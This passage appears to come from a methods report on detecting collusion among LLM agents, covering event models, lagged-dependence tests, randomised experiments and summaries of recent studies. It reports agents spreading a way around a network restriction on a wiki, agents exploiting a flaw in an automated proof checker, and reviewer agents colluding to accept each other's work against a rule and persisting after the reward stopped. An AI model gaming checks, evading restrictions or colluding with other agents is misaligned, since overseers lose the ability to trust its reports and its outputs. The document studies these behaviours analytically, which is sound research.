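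Shared training can also produce a joint outcome without any messages. Huynh and colleagues' groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, because all six habitually contributed exactly their share. With one of the six replaced by a Qwen3-235B agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Comparing the six copies with placebo copies would correctly show that they had not made an agreement, but it would also cancel out the effect of the habit that made them succeed.

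An investigator who wants to know whether agents broke a rule against messaging each other should therefore hold shared training fixed, but a regulator worried about high prices may not want to. In the pricing example, both sellers charge a high price on 41% of days, compared with 25% if the sellers were unrelated. If the sellers respond to the forecast in the same way because they run on the same model, customers pay more because of that similarity, even though the sellers never communicated.

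## Using the order of events to separate influence from coincidence

If A01 and A02 both raise their prices on Tuesday, they may be following the same forecast. But if A02 raises its price an hour after A01 day after day, a forecast that reaches both at the same moment is a less convincing explanation. A01 can only have influenced A02 if it acted first and A02 could see what it did.

Order alone is weak evidence of influence, because when two agents give the same answer, one of them usually gives it first. If two unconnected agents, A01 and A02, work at the same pace and give the same answer on ten tasks, A01 will be first on all ten only about once in a thousand times. But if A01 starts work in the morning and A02 in the evening, A01 will be first every time. An analyst should therefore compare the actual order with the order that the agents' start times alone would produce.

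Access is harder to establish. The wiki release doesn't include page views, but according to collusion.wiki, OpenAI's web-fetching tool usually requested a page within several minutes of an agent's edit. The investigators counted 380,901 requests from the tool in June. These requests don't identify which agent was reading, and it may have been the editing agent checking its own edit. An agent can also read a message and ignore it. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore models exposure and influence separately. It uses one network to represent whose messages an agent has seen and another to represent how much weight the agent gives them.

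### Relational event models

A pair table can record that A01 and A02 exchanged 50 messages, but not that 49 of them were replies. Relational event models, which Carter Butts proposed in 2008, keep the order. They give every possible next interaction a rate that depends on the two agents' traits and on what has happened so far. A simple version for messages from agent i to agent j is

λᵢⱼ(t) = λᵢ(t) × exp(β·Sameᵢⱼ + ρ·Replyᵢⱼ(t))

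- λᵢ(t) is how often agent i sends messages at time t.
- Sameᵢⱼ is 1 if the agents share a model family and 0 if not.
- Replyᵢⱼ(t) is 1 if j has sent i a message in the past hour and 0 if not.

The rate is zero for any pair that cannot interact at time t. Perry and Wolfe (2010), in *Point process modeling for directed interaction networks*, use a model of this form with terms for shared groups and recent messages.

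Suppose sharing a family multiplies the rate by 1.5 and a recent message multiplies it by 10. B01 is the only agent that has messaged A01 in the past hour. If A01 now sends a message, the chances are:

| Possible receivers | Number | Weight of each | Chance that one of them gets the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other A agents | 19 | 1.5 | 49.6% |
| B01 | 1 | 10 | 17.4% |
| Other B agents | 19 | 1 | 33.0% |

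Without its recent message, B01 would have had a 2.1% chance of being the receiver. The analyst chooses the values of β and ρ that maximize the probability of the receivers recorded in the log. The sender's own activity, λᵢ(t), cancels out of these probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to model it.

In a regression of message counts, 50 messages between A01 and A02 would look like a strong preference for agents in the same family. In the event model, the 49 replies mostly affect the estimate of ρ, while the estimate of β depends mainly on whom agents contact when they are not replying.

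Most conversation consists of replies, so a large reply term is not evidence of collusion. In *A Relational Event Approach to Modeling Behavioral Dynamics*, Butts and Marcum (2017) analyse 481 radio calls among 37 people in a police unit that responded to the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001. In an early version of their model, being called multiplied the rate of calling straight back by about 1,520. The multiplier fell to about 133 after they added terms for how recently two people had been in touch. But the recency effect is also at full strength for someone who has just received a call, and the two effects together still multiply the rate by about 1,440. Most of the apparent drop therefore comes from how the model divides one tendency between two terms, and an analyst should be careful about interpreting either term alone.

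Differences between agents can also look like effects of past events. If A01, A02 and A03 are all unusually active, the log will often show A01 messaging A02, A02 messaging A03, and A01 messaging A03, even if none of them introduced the other two. *Nodal heterogeneity can induce ghost triadic effects in relational event models* (2022) describes this problem and addresses it by adding random effects for the agents. The sender term in the formula above doesn't account for receivers that are popular with everyone.

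The model also assumes a complete log. Short replies may be missing from the wiki's records, which would probably make ρ too small. *Introduction to Relational Event Modelling* (Boschi and Wit, 2026) points out a related problem at the start of a log, where every count of past interactions is zero even if the agents already knew each other. The wiki's log has this problem because, according to collusion.wiki, the agents' first internal communication at OpenAI came before their first successful edit on the wiki.

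Size is less of an obstacle, because sampling reduces the number of comparisons. In principle, each event must be compared with all the pairs that could have interacted instead, and the wiki's labelled identities form about 9.6 million directed pairs. Boschi and Wit compare each event with only one such pair, drawn at random. *Reliability of relational event model estimates under sampling* (2019) applies sampling to a log of 360 million events. Wiki posts are harder to model because they have no single receiver. Perry and Wolfe show that treating a message to several people as several separate messages can bias the estimates.

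### Lagged dependence and shifted timelines

For actions without a stated receiver, such as price changes, an analyst can test whether one agent's past helps to predict another's next move. A common measure is transfer entropy:

T = I(Yₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ)

Here Yₜ is A01's price today, and Xₜ and Xₜ₊₁ are A02's prices today and tomorrow. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. T is how much knowing A01's price today reduces uncertainty about A02's price tomorrow when the analyst already knows A02's price today.

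If A01 picks a high or low price at random every day, and A02 copies A01's choice from the previous day 90% of the time, transfer entropy is 0.53 bits from A01 to A02 and zero in the other direction. Their prices on the same day are uncorrelated, so a test that ignores the lag would not detect the influence.

A delayed common cause can produce the same pattern. Suppose A01 follows today's forecast 90% of the time and A02 follows yesterday's 90% of the time, perhaps because A02's operator delivers the forecast late. Transfer entropy from A01 to A02 is then 0.32 bits, though neither agent affects the other. It falls to zero if the analyst also conditions on yesterday's forecast.

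In short logs, estimates of transfer entropy tend to be above zero even for unrelated agents. Analysts therefore compare the estimate with those from surrogate data, which are artificial versions of the log that lack the dependence being tested. One method shifts A01's whole timeline by, say, nine days and moves whatever runs past the end back to the beginning. This preserves A01's own rhythm but breaks its alignment with A02. *JIDT* (2014), which describes software for these measures, notes that the surrogates must preserve the relationship between A02's past and its next move. It adds that shifting is valid only if the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time.

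The wiki doesn't meet that condition, because most of the edits came in one week. Shifting an agent's timeline by two weeks would move its edits to a period when hardly anyone else was active, and almost any real pair would look coordinated by comparison. Shifts can also destroy a shared daily schedule, so if two agents run only in the mornings, the analyst should shift by whole days.

Very small shifts cause the opposite problem. If A01 changes its price only once a week, moving its timeline by a day leaves it almost unchanged. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) found this problem in research on brain responses to sound and other stimuli, where short recordings allowed too few sufficiently different shifts. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026), a study of rock-paper-scissors, left out shifts close to zero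 for this reason. Many wiki agents may have been active for only an hour or two, which is too short for this method.

Even a well-chosen shift breaks A01's alignment with the forecast as well as with A02. A stronger link in the real data than in the surrogates therefore shows that timing matters, but the analyst still has to rule out causes that affect both agents, such as the forecast.

### Coordination without messages

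Tests on pairs can miss dependence that involves a group. Suppose A01 and A02 each choose a high or low price at random, and sales rise exactly when their prices differ. Neither price alone helps predict whether sales rise, but the two together predict it perfectly. Researchers use the term "synergy" for information that only the combination provides.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, trying to make the group's sum equal a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. They exchanged no messages, saw no one else's guesses and did not know the size of the group. If all ten reacted to the feedback the same way, the sum tended to swing around the target, so they had to behave differently from one another to succeed.

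Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game, another also gave each agent a personality, and the last added an instruction to think about what the others might guess. One of his measures was

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t and Xₖₜ is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target. A positive S means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do when their contributions are added up.

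As controls, Riedl shuffled guesses among the agents within each round, shuffled the order of the rounds and removed time trends. He also simulated groups of simple agents that kept halving the range of possible answers without considering the other agents.

S was significant at the 5% level in only about 3.5% of individual groups, fewer than chance would produce. The evidence came from pooling the groups, which gave a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. After Riedl subtracted the values from shuffled data, S was typically above zero with all three prompts. A different measure, based on how well the behaviour of pairs of agents predicted their joint future behaviour, was significant in about 32% of groups. But in a stricter version, which divided guesses into three levels instead of two and removed the behaviour of the simulated agents, the result was significant only for the groups told to think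 about others (p = 0.025). Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

Riedl describes the time shuffle inconsistently. The main text describes a shuffle that preserves each agent's dynamics but breaks the alignment between agents. The appendix describes moving blocks of rounds for all agents together, which keeps them aligned within each round. The appendix's shuffle tests whether the order of rounds matters, but it can't show by itself that the agents were adapting to one another. The simulated agents are a better control for that, because they react to the same feedback without trying to coordinate.

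*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the experiment as a way to check claims that a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts. For collusion, it mainly shows that a similar pattern in a log would not be evidence of a hidden channel, because these agents could coordinate only tacitly, through the feedback they shared.

### Following a distinctive item

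Agents often choose the same price or number by coincidence. A stronger test follows an item that two agents are unlikely to produce independently, such as an odd page name or an unusual method:

1. Find the item's first appearance and the agent that produced it.
2. List the later users and when each first used it.
3. Check whether each of them had read a page or received a message containing the item beforehand.
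4. Run isolated copies of the same model on the same task, and count how many produce the item anyway.

If one isolated copy in 1,000 produces the item, the chance that at least three of 39 other agents would produce it independently is about one in 110,000, but if one copy in 20 produces it, the chance is 31%. An item that looks bizarre to a person may be a common output for copies of the same model.

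On the wiki, an agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another agent claimed to have used it successfully. The short delay is consistent with influence. But the investigators could see only what the agents wrote, so they could not check whether the second agent had read the post or found the method itself.

The order of events is clearer in a Google DeepMind experiment described in *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026). In it, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. After the agents had solved 37 correctly, one of them found a flaw in the automated proof checker. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents could study the exploit, and agents then also spread it through direct messages. It moved through the group in roughly 27 minutes, and the agents used it for the remaining 34 problems.

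The trail includes a first user, two channels and a sequence of later users. About 9% of the agents became exploiters, and another 5% took up the exploit after initially following the rules. About 24% became whistleblowers, and 62% remained unaware of the exploit. If everyone in the first three groups knew about it, a little over a third of the informed agents used it. An analyst who treated every exposed agent as a follower would mistake the whistleblowers for accomplices.

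The agents also had a shared incentive to cheat. The system closed each problem once it had accepted a solution, so honest agents risked losing the remaining problems to faster rivals. Some agents might eventually have found the flaw without help, and 27 minutes is too short to tell how many. A group with no shared library or messages would give a better estimate.

Studies of people show that much apparent spread can have other causes. *Detecting Social Influence in Event Cascades by Comparing Discriminative Rankers* (2018) describes a test that repeatedly shuffles the order in which the same people adopted something. If people adopt after their friends just as often in the shuffled orders, the real order provides no evidence of influence. *Probabilistic Causal Analysis of Social Influence* (2018) reports that researchers who applied this kind of test to Flickr found that friends used similar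 photo tags, but could not attribute the similarity to influence. In a Yahoo study described in *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds* (2016), researchers used 46 attributes to match people who had a friend already using a service with similar people who did not, and found that most adoption was independent of influence.

### Did deletions reduce activity on the wiki?

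Timing can also help estimate the effect of an intervention. Murtuza compared the number of edits to a page in the seven days before and after the wiki's moderator deleted it. Across the 3,969 deletions he could match to pages, edits fell by an average of 0.599 (p ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁷). He interprets this as a sign that deletion suppressed activity more often than it provoked a response.

The fall is real, but the study has no comparison pages to show what would have happened without the deletions. Suppose an agent creates a page on Monday, saves it once and never returns, and the moderator deletes it on Wednesday. The count falls from one to zero, even though the deletion made no difference. If 60% of deletions were like this and the counts for the rest did not change, the average change would be −0.6, almost exactly what Murtuza found. The tiny p-value rules out random fluctuation, but it does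 not rule out an ordinary decline after a burst of edits.

The agents' sudden stop on 22 June makes a decline even more likely. For any page deleted after 15 June, the following seven days run past 22 June and so include time when the agents had stopped. Most of the edits came between 16 and 22 June, so this probably affects many of the deletions.

The order in which the moderator deleted pages could provide a better comparison. According to collusion.wiki, an agent noticed that he was working alphabetically. A page beginning with C might therefore be deleted several days before an equally busy page beginning with T, regardless of how agents used either one, and an analyst could compare the two during those days. If edits fell from 1.2 to 0.4 per page on the deleted pages and from 1.2 to 0.6 on the pages not yet deleted, the estimated effect of deletion would be a drop of 0.2 edits per page,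 because edits fell by 0.6 even without deletion.

This works only if page names are unrelated to future activity. The agent that noticed the pattern gave a backup page a name beginning with ZZZ so that it would last longer. After that, agents might have given names late in the alphabet to the pages they most wanted to keep, so the analyst should use only pages created before that backup page. Agents might also have moved from deleted pages to surviving ones, which would make deletion seem to reduce activity more than it did. Comparing groups of pages that served different tasks would reduce this problem.

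### What the restored pages show

Some agents responded to deletions. The 62 restorations by 53 agents are more reliable evidence of this than the average change in edits, because each one reversed a particular deletion. But the restorations do not show that the agents had been in contact.

An agent could have restored its own page from its own notes. An agent with the same question could also have chosen the same page name without knowing about the earlier version. About 27 of the 62 restorations contained the vocabulary that agents used to relay information. This suggests that those agents expected others to read the pages, but not that anyone did.

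A restored page would be evidence of contact only if a different agent from the original author restored it and the restored page contained distinctive text from the deleted version. The analyst would also have to check that the text didn't come from the question or from a web page that both agents had read. Even then, the agent might have copied the text from the wiki without exchanging a message with its author.

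## Experiments that change partners, labels or models

When an agent restores a deleted wiki page with text from the old version, an analyst can only guess how the agent got that text. An operator who can rerun the agents can control what each one sees, and can also randomly assign its partners, the name it shows to other agents, or the model it runs on. Random assignment is unrelated, on average, to the hidden traits, tasks and schedules that might otherwise explain the result.

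| What the experimenter randomises | What the comparison can show | What it rules out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | How agents behave with one kind of partner rather than another | Agents selecting partners who resemble them | Whom the agents would have chosen |
| Visible labels | The effect of the name that others see | Differences between the models behind the names | Why agents respond to the name |
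| Models | The effect of running on one model rather than another | Differences in the goods, owners and instructions behind the agents | Which feature of the model matters |
| Open or closed channel | The effect of being able to exchange messages | Shared training, tasks and operators | Which message mattered, if any |

Suppose an experimenter randomly pairs the 40 agents in the made-up log for every negotiation, and same-family pairs still reach more deals than mixed ones. Random pairing rules out selective partnering and unequal chances to meet as explanations for the gap. Agents may simply understand their own family better. But random pairing also means the experiment can't show whom the agents would have picked. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's network simulations avoided this problem by drawing the candidates at random and letting the agent choose among them.

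Closing the communication channel between randomly chosen pairs of agents makes them placebo pairs, which have the same common causes as the other pairs, apart from chance differences. If the two groups differ by more than chance in how often their pairs agree, the difference is the effect of opening the channel. That effect may not come entirely from messages, because agents might act differently just from knowing that others can write to them. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites an experiment called *Colosseum*, in which a private channel let agents on workplace tasks form coalitions that gained at their team's expense.

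### When one agent's treatment affects another

These comparisons usually assume that treating one agent leaves the others' outcomes unchanged. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, and markets often violate it. Suppose 20 selling agents share 100 jobs, five each. An experimenter gives ten of them a private channel, which they use to win six jobs each, leaving four for each of the others. Comparing the two groups suggests that the channel gains an agent two extra jobs. But if all 20 had the channel, they would still share 100 jobs, and the average gain would be zero. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) describes an auction experiment by Blake and Coey in which this kind of interference among bidders made the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

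One remedy is to randomise both sides of the market. *Multiple Randomization Designs* (2021) proposes assigning treatment to buyer-seller pairs instead of single agents. An example in *Regression Adjustments for Double Randomization in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) has four buyers and eight sellers, of which the experimenter selects two buyers and four sellers. If a channel opens only between two selected agents, there are eight pairs with a channel. The other 24 split evenly into pairs with only a selected buyer, pairs with only a selected seller, and pairs with neither. In a larger market with the same design, the deal rates might be:

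| | Selected seller | Unselected seller |
|---|---|---|
| Selected buyer | 30% (channel open) | 16% |
| Unselected buyer | 18% | 20% |

Pairs without a channel make deals 18% of the time on average, so comparing them with pairs that have one gives an effect of 12 points. The effect is only ten points when the comparison is limited to pairs in which neither agent was selected. When the seller is unselected, selected buyers make deals four points less often than unselected buyers do. *Randomization Inference in Two-Sided Market Experiments* (2025) calls this kind of difference a buyer spillover effect. It is useful for studying collusion because it measures what outsiders lose when two agents can talk privately. The loss might still have an innocent cause, such as selected buyers having less time for other sellers.

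This analysis assumes local interference, which means that a pair's outcome may depend only on its own treatment, the share of sellers with whom its buyer has a channel, and the share of buyers with whom its seller has one. Pairs with two unselected agents then behave as they would if no channel existed. The assumption fails if unselected buyers lose business with selected sellers and turn to unselected ones, because pairs of unselected agents then make more deals too. The experimenter could avoid the problem by running many separate markets and opening channels throughout half of them, but each market would then count as roughly one observation.

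### Separating the name from the model

In an ordinary log, agents from the same family run on similar models and often share a visible name too. To separate the two, an experimenter could show half of the A agents and half of the B agents in the made-up log under the other family's name. The results might look like this:

| | Same visible name | Different visible names |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 54 deals from 180 pairs (30%) | 44 from 200 (22%) |
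| Different models | 56 from 200 (28%) | 40 from 200 (20%) |

Sharing a name adds eight percentage points whether or not the agents share a model, and sharing a model adds two. If names were truthful, same-family pairs would share both and mixed pairs would share neither, which accounts for the original ten-point gap. A regression on the original log couldn't separate the two effects, because the "same model" and "same name" columns would be identical.

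Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), with groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents from three, four and five model families. The agents played two games. In Leader Election, they voted until at least 75% of them supported the same leader. In Exclusion, they voted to remove one another until only a few remained. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote, with a short message, to two peers of its choice. The whole group succeeded or failed together, so agents gained nothing by favouring their own family.

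The researchers varied only what the agents knew about one another. Unlabelled agents saw no family names, labelled agents saw the true ones, and mislabelled agents all had false ones. Each configuration had 50 runs.

#### Measuring factions

The analysis of each run has four steps:

1. Build an agreement graph, a network with a weight for each ordered pair of agents. If A01 sends its vote to A02 in four rounds, and A02's next vote matches it after three of them, the weight from A01 to A02 is 0.75.
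2. Divide the average weight between agents with the same label by the average weight between agents with different labels. This is the edge density ratio, and it is about 1 if labels don't matter.
3. Reshuffle the labels among the agents 1,000 times, recalculate the ratio each time, and find how often it is at least as high as the real one.
4. Let a program sort the agents into communities that agree often, without using the labels. A score called adjusted mutual information then compares the communities with the labels. It is near zero if they are unrelated and 1 if they coincide.

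A high edge density ratio shows that agents with the same label agree more, but the group might still have no distinct camps, so the researchers also measure communities. For each configuration, they run four tests on the 50 results. The first combines the p-values from the reshuffling, and the second checks whether the logarithm of the ratio is above zero on average. The other two check in different ways whether the community score tends to be above zero. To allow for multiple tests, the four p-values, in increasing order, must be at most 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. They call a configuration factional only if it passes all four tests.

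All 24 labelled or mislabelled configurations passed, and none of the 12 unlabelled ones did. The average community scores were:

| Labels agents saw | Communities compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True | True families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| False | Visible labels | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| False | True families | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.29 |

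When the labels were false, the communities followed the labels. They would have followed the true families if agents had recognised relatives by their writing or reasoning. The true families still passed the four tests in two mislabelled configurations, because the true and visible groups overlapped. Both configurations had nine agents in families of four, three and two. With those sizes, giving every agent a false label always leaves all the members of at least one true family with the same visible label.

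The names' reputations don't explain the split either. When Del Giudice and colleagues replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral, every configuration again passed the tests, and the community score for one version of Exclusion reached 0.95.

#### Contact, agreement and influence

The edge density ratio combines how often agents contact each other with how often they agree once in contact. Pairs that never made contact get a weight of zero, so the ratio rises when agents write mainly to peers with their own label, even if they agree equally often with everyone who writes to them. Suppose nine agents form three groups of three, which gives 18 ordered pairs with the same label and 54 with different labels. If 15 same-label pairs and 27 different-label pairs make contact, and recipients match the sender's vote half the time in both cases, the average weights are 0.42 and 0.25,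 and the ratio is 1.67. With true labels, the ratios in Leader Election ranged from 1.65 to 2.46, so selective contact alone could produce ratios at the lower end. Reporting the contact rate and the agreement rate among pairs in contact would separate the two behaviours.

Agreement doesn't prove that one agent persuaded another. If every agent labelled "Qwen" votes for a "Qwen" candidate from the first round, their votes will match regardless of the messages they send. The experiment establishes that visible labels caused the alignment, but the agreement graph can't show whether it came through messages or through separate decisions based on the same label. Randomly blocking some messages while leaving the labels visible would help distinguish these two explanations.

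The split hurt performance. Groups in Leader Election needed about 1.4 times as many rounds when they saw true labels, and in Exclusion with 12 agents, their chance of success was 0.61 times that of unlabelled groups. The size of the effect also depends on the models. Removing the Gemma model from balanced groups of nine lowered the community score in Leader Election from 0.53 to 0.27. Del Giudice and colleagues tested only open-weight models in text games, so agents with stronger reasons to choose particular partners may behave differently.

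An analyst working from a log should record which names the agents could see, because a same-family gap on a site that displays model names may disappear on one that hides them, even if the agents are otherwise identical.

### Random models in Project Deal

In two of its four markets, Anthropic's Project Deal randomly assigned each participant's agent to Opus or the weaker Haiku. In the other two, every agent ran on Opus. Participants couldn't step in once trading started. They didn't know how the markets differed, so they could not have adjusted their goods or instructions to suit a better model.

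The estimate of 2.07 extra deals with Opus comes from a regression with person fixed effects. Like pair fixed effects, these remove lasting differences, in this case between participants, such as how popular their goods were. The estimate therefore depends only on people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and Anthropic reports that there were 28 of them. Allowing for differences between the two markets raised the estimate only slightly, to 2.11.

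The price estimates compare sales of the same item because raw averages mix different goods. The regression covers all 782 deals and estimates that Opus had an advantage of $2.68 as a seller and $2.45 as a buyer. For 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more. In the raw averages, Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated buyer effect of $2.45, perhaps partly because the two kinds of buyer bought different things.

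#### Who traded with whom

The two mixed markets produced 364 deals:

| | Opus buyer | Haiku buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Opus seller | 115 | 93 |
| Haiku seller | 104 | 52 |

Of the deals, 167 (46%) were between agents running the same model. Random pairing, with each model's number of sales and purchases unchanged, would have produced about 187, or slightly fewer because no agent can buy from itself. The odds ratio is 0.62 and the assortativity coefficient is about −0.11, so if anything, agents traded more with agents running the other model.

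Two possible reasons are that Opus agents found Haiku agents profitable to deal with and that Haiku sellers' lower prices attracted Opus buyers. Random assignment makes it unlikely that Opus agents happened to represent people whose goods Haiku's participants wanted, but models were assigned only twice, so some imbalance is possible. A test that treats the deals as independent gives a p-value of about 0.03, which overstates the evidence because the same 69 people's agents made all the deals.

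With a list of who sold to whom, an analyst could run a better test by repeatedly reassigning the two models among the participants in each market and recalculating the odds ratio. This would test matching by model but not by model family, because Opus and Haiku are closely related models from one developer, so every pair in Project Deal is a same-family pair under the definition used for the made-up log. The market also had no pairs of agents with an open or closed private channel, so an analyst can't identify collusion from its deal counts.

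#### Did Opus take deals from Haiku?

An Opus agent may have gained deals partly by taking them from others, so upgrading everyone might not add 2.07 deals per person. The all-Opus markets offer a rough check. In a mixed market, about half of the 69 agents ran on Haiku. If upgrading each one added 2.07 deals without affecting anyone else, the market would gain about 36 deals, because each deal involves two people. The mixed markets averaged 182 deals, so an all-Opus market should have about 218. If all the extra deals had been taken from others, it would have 182.

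The two all-Opus markets averaged 209 deals, which suggests that most of the gain was new trade. However, one had 186 and the other 232, so four markets are too few to rule out either possibility.

### Replacing one of two colluding agents

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) gives agents a rule that they can gain by breaking together, which Project Deal did not. Cahyono describes and extends the experiment. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a piece of code for bugs and then accept or reject the other's work. They may accept only after reading the other's complete log, which is at least 2,000 characters long, but Cahyono's version limits each message to 200 characters, so the rule requires them to reject everything. However, an agent earns points when its verdict correctly reflects the quality of the other's work, so accepting usually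 earns more points. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

In Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment, 94% of runs across ten models became collusive. Some agents agreed openly to accept each other's summaries. In other cases, one agent privately decided to relax the rule. The other might then have reacted to its acceptances, or might have reached the same decision alone because it received the same rewards. Each route ends with both agents accepting, so an analyst can't distinguish them from a log of verdicts. An analyst could find the open agreements in a log that includes the chat, but would need further experiments to tell whether the second agent reacted to the first or decided independently.

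Cahyono saved the histories of pairs that had already colluded and continued each one under several conditions. Resuming the same history holds the agents' past fixed, which an analyst comparing different pairs in a log can't do. Each of the three models contributed 15 histories. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
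|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Ten-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat erased | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |

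Removing the incentive did not reliably stop collusion, although pairs that were never rewarded never colluded. An analyst who looks only for a current incentive could therefore miss collusion that began under an earlier one.

Replacing one agent after the reward had stopped ended all joint acceptance because the newcomers rejected everything. The remaining agents still accepted 73%, 99% and 56% of the newcomers' work for the three models, which suggests that their conduct did not depend on the original partnership. A table of individual verdicts would reveal this continued rule-breaking, but a table of pairs would show only that collusion had ended.

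Even before the replacement, the agents may have been acting largely from individual habit. After the reward stopped without notice, GPT-6-Luna agents with their original partners accepted in 88% of verdicts, and both accepted in 78% of episodes. If each agent accepted independently 88% of the time, both would accept in about 77% of episodes. The averages are therefore not evidence that the agents coordinated their acceptances from one episode to the next, though particular pairs may have.

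When the reward continued, the remaining colluder often made it easier for collusion to return. Among Gemini pairs, collusion returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs with one colluder, compared with 4 of 15 with two fresh agents. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, even when both agents were fresh. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model from the colluder, so a shared model wasn't necessary.

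Gemini and DeepSeek pairs kept accepting in every episode after the reward silently stopped, whether or not their collusion had begun with an open agreement. An open agreement made more difference when Cahyono erased the chat. Gemini pairs that had agreed openly still colluded in 96% of episodes, compared with 22% for other Gemini pairs, perhaps because the agents had restated the agreement elsewhere in their memories. Only five of the Gemini histories began with an open agreement, so this difference needs checking on more pairs.

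Cahyono also removed the message limit so that complete logs could fit, and planted faults in Bob's work. Agents that had colluded accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, about as rarely as agents whose memories had been erased. Cahyono made both changes at once, so these figures are not directly comparable with the acceptance rates in the table. They show that the agents could check each other's work properly when the rule allowed it.

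It is debatable whether conduct that starts under an impossible rule should count as collusion. Cahyono thinks the agents adapted reasonably at first and that the problem is that they persisted. If the definition of collusion requires a victim, an analyst would also have to show that someone relied on the checks and was harmed by the missing ones. The experiment used only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes, so it may overstate how persistent the conduct is in general.

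### In-group favour and similarity signals

Labels had a large effect in Del Giudice and colleagues' games, where agents gave up nothing directly by favouring their own label. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that having to give something up makes a big difference. Agents in two arbitrarily named groups had ten points to divide between a member of their own group and a member of the other. In one version they had to give all the points away, and in the other they could keep some.

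With GPT-4.1 mini and no history of past rounds, agents that had to give away all their points favoured their own group by 6.23 points more when they saw the labels than when they didn't. When they could keep points, this label effect fell to 1.84 points. Across the 12 models with a large label effect, the median effect fell from about six points to about two.

Seeing how others behaved affected agents more when giving was costly. After ten rounds of play, GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism was 3.77 points higher than with labels alone. Chen then wrote artificial histories to control what the agents had seen. Favouritism nearly vanished when both groups had treated each other equally, and reversed when the agent's own group had favoured the other group. All 15 OpenAI models in the study followed this pattern.

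A same-family gap in a long log may therefore come from habits the agents picked up in earlier interactions. Two markets with identical models and labels could develop opposite gaps if their first few rounds went differently. This is another reason to test fresh copies of the agents and to compare early deals with later ones.

Results from older models may not apply to newer ones. GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies after live rounds, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also split them about evenly. But Astra still responded strongly to an artificial history in which the groups had favoured themselves, so its even splits don't show that group behaviour has no effect on it. The wording of the instructions also mattered, since rewriting them in plain prose entirely removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini.

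Telling agents that they face a copy of themselves does not always increase cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of different models play a 20-round game. In each round, a model could keep its ten points or contribute some to a pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. They falsely told some models that their opponent was the same model, and told others only that it was another AI agent.

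When both models were instructed to put collective welfare first, they contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round if told they were playing against themselves. For two models with selfish instructions, the paper's results table shows contributions rising by 2.0 to 3.3 points, but its text says they fell. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked the models to explain their choices. After these changes, no average difference exceeded 1.3 points and several changed direction, so a shared name has no fixed effect on cooperation.

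Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave agents a similarity score instead of a name. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets nothing. An agent that plans to cooperate considers defecting, and believes that the other would make the same switch with probability b. Defecting then has an expected payoff of

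b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

This is less than 2 when b is above one half, so a selfish agent that reasons this way would cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. The reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice need not cause the other's. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would defect at any level of similarity.

Six of the nine models moved from always defecting at a similarity score of 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came before the score reached 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. Similarity had much less effect in a game with more than two players, so it is less likely to sustain collusion in a large ring.

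These results may differ from Long and Teplica's partly because of what the agents believed they shared. An agent given a similarity score knows how alike its behaviour and its partner's are, while an agent given a model name has to guess. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected their partner to reason as they did, rather than on whether the two shared a model.

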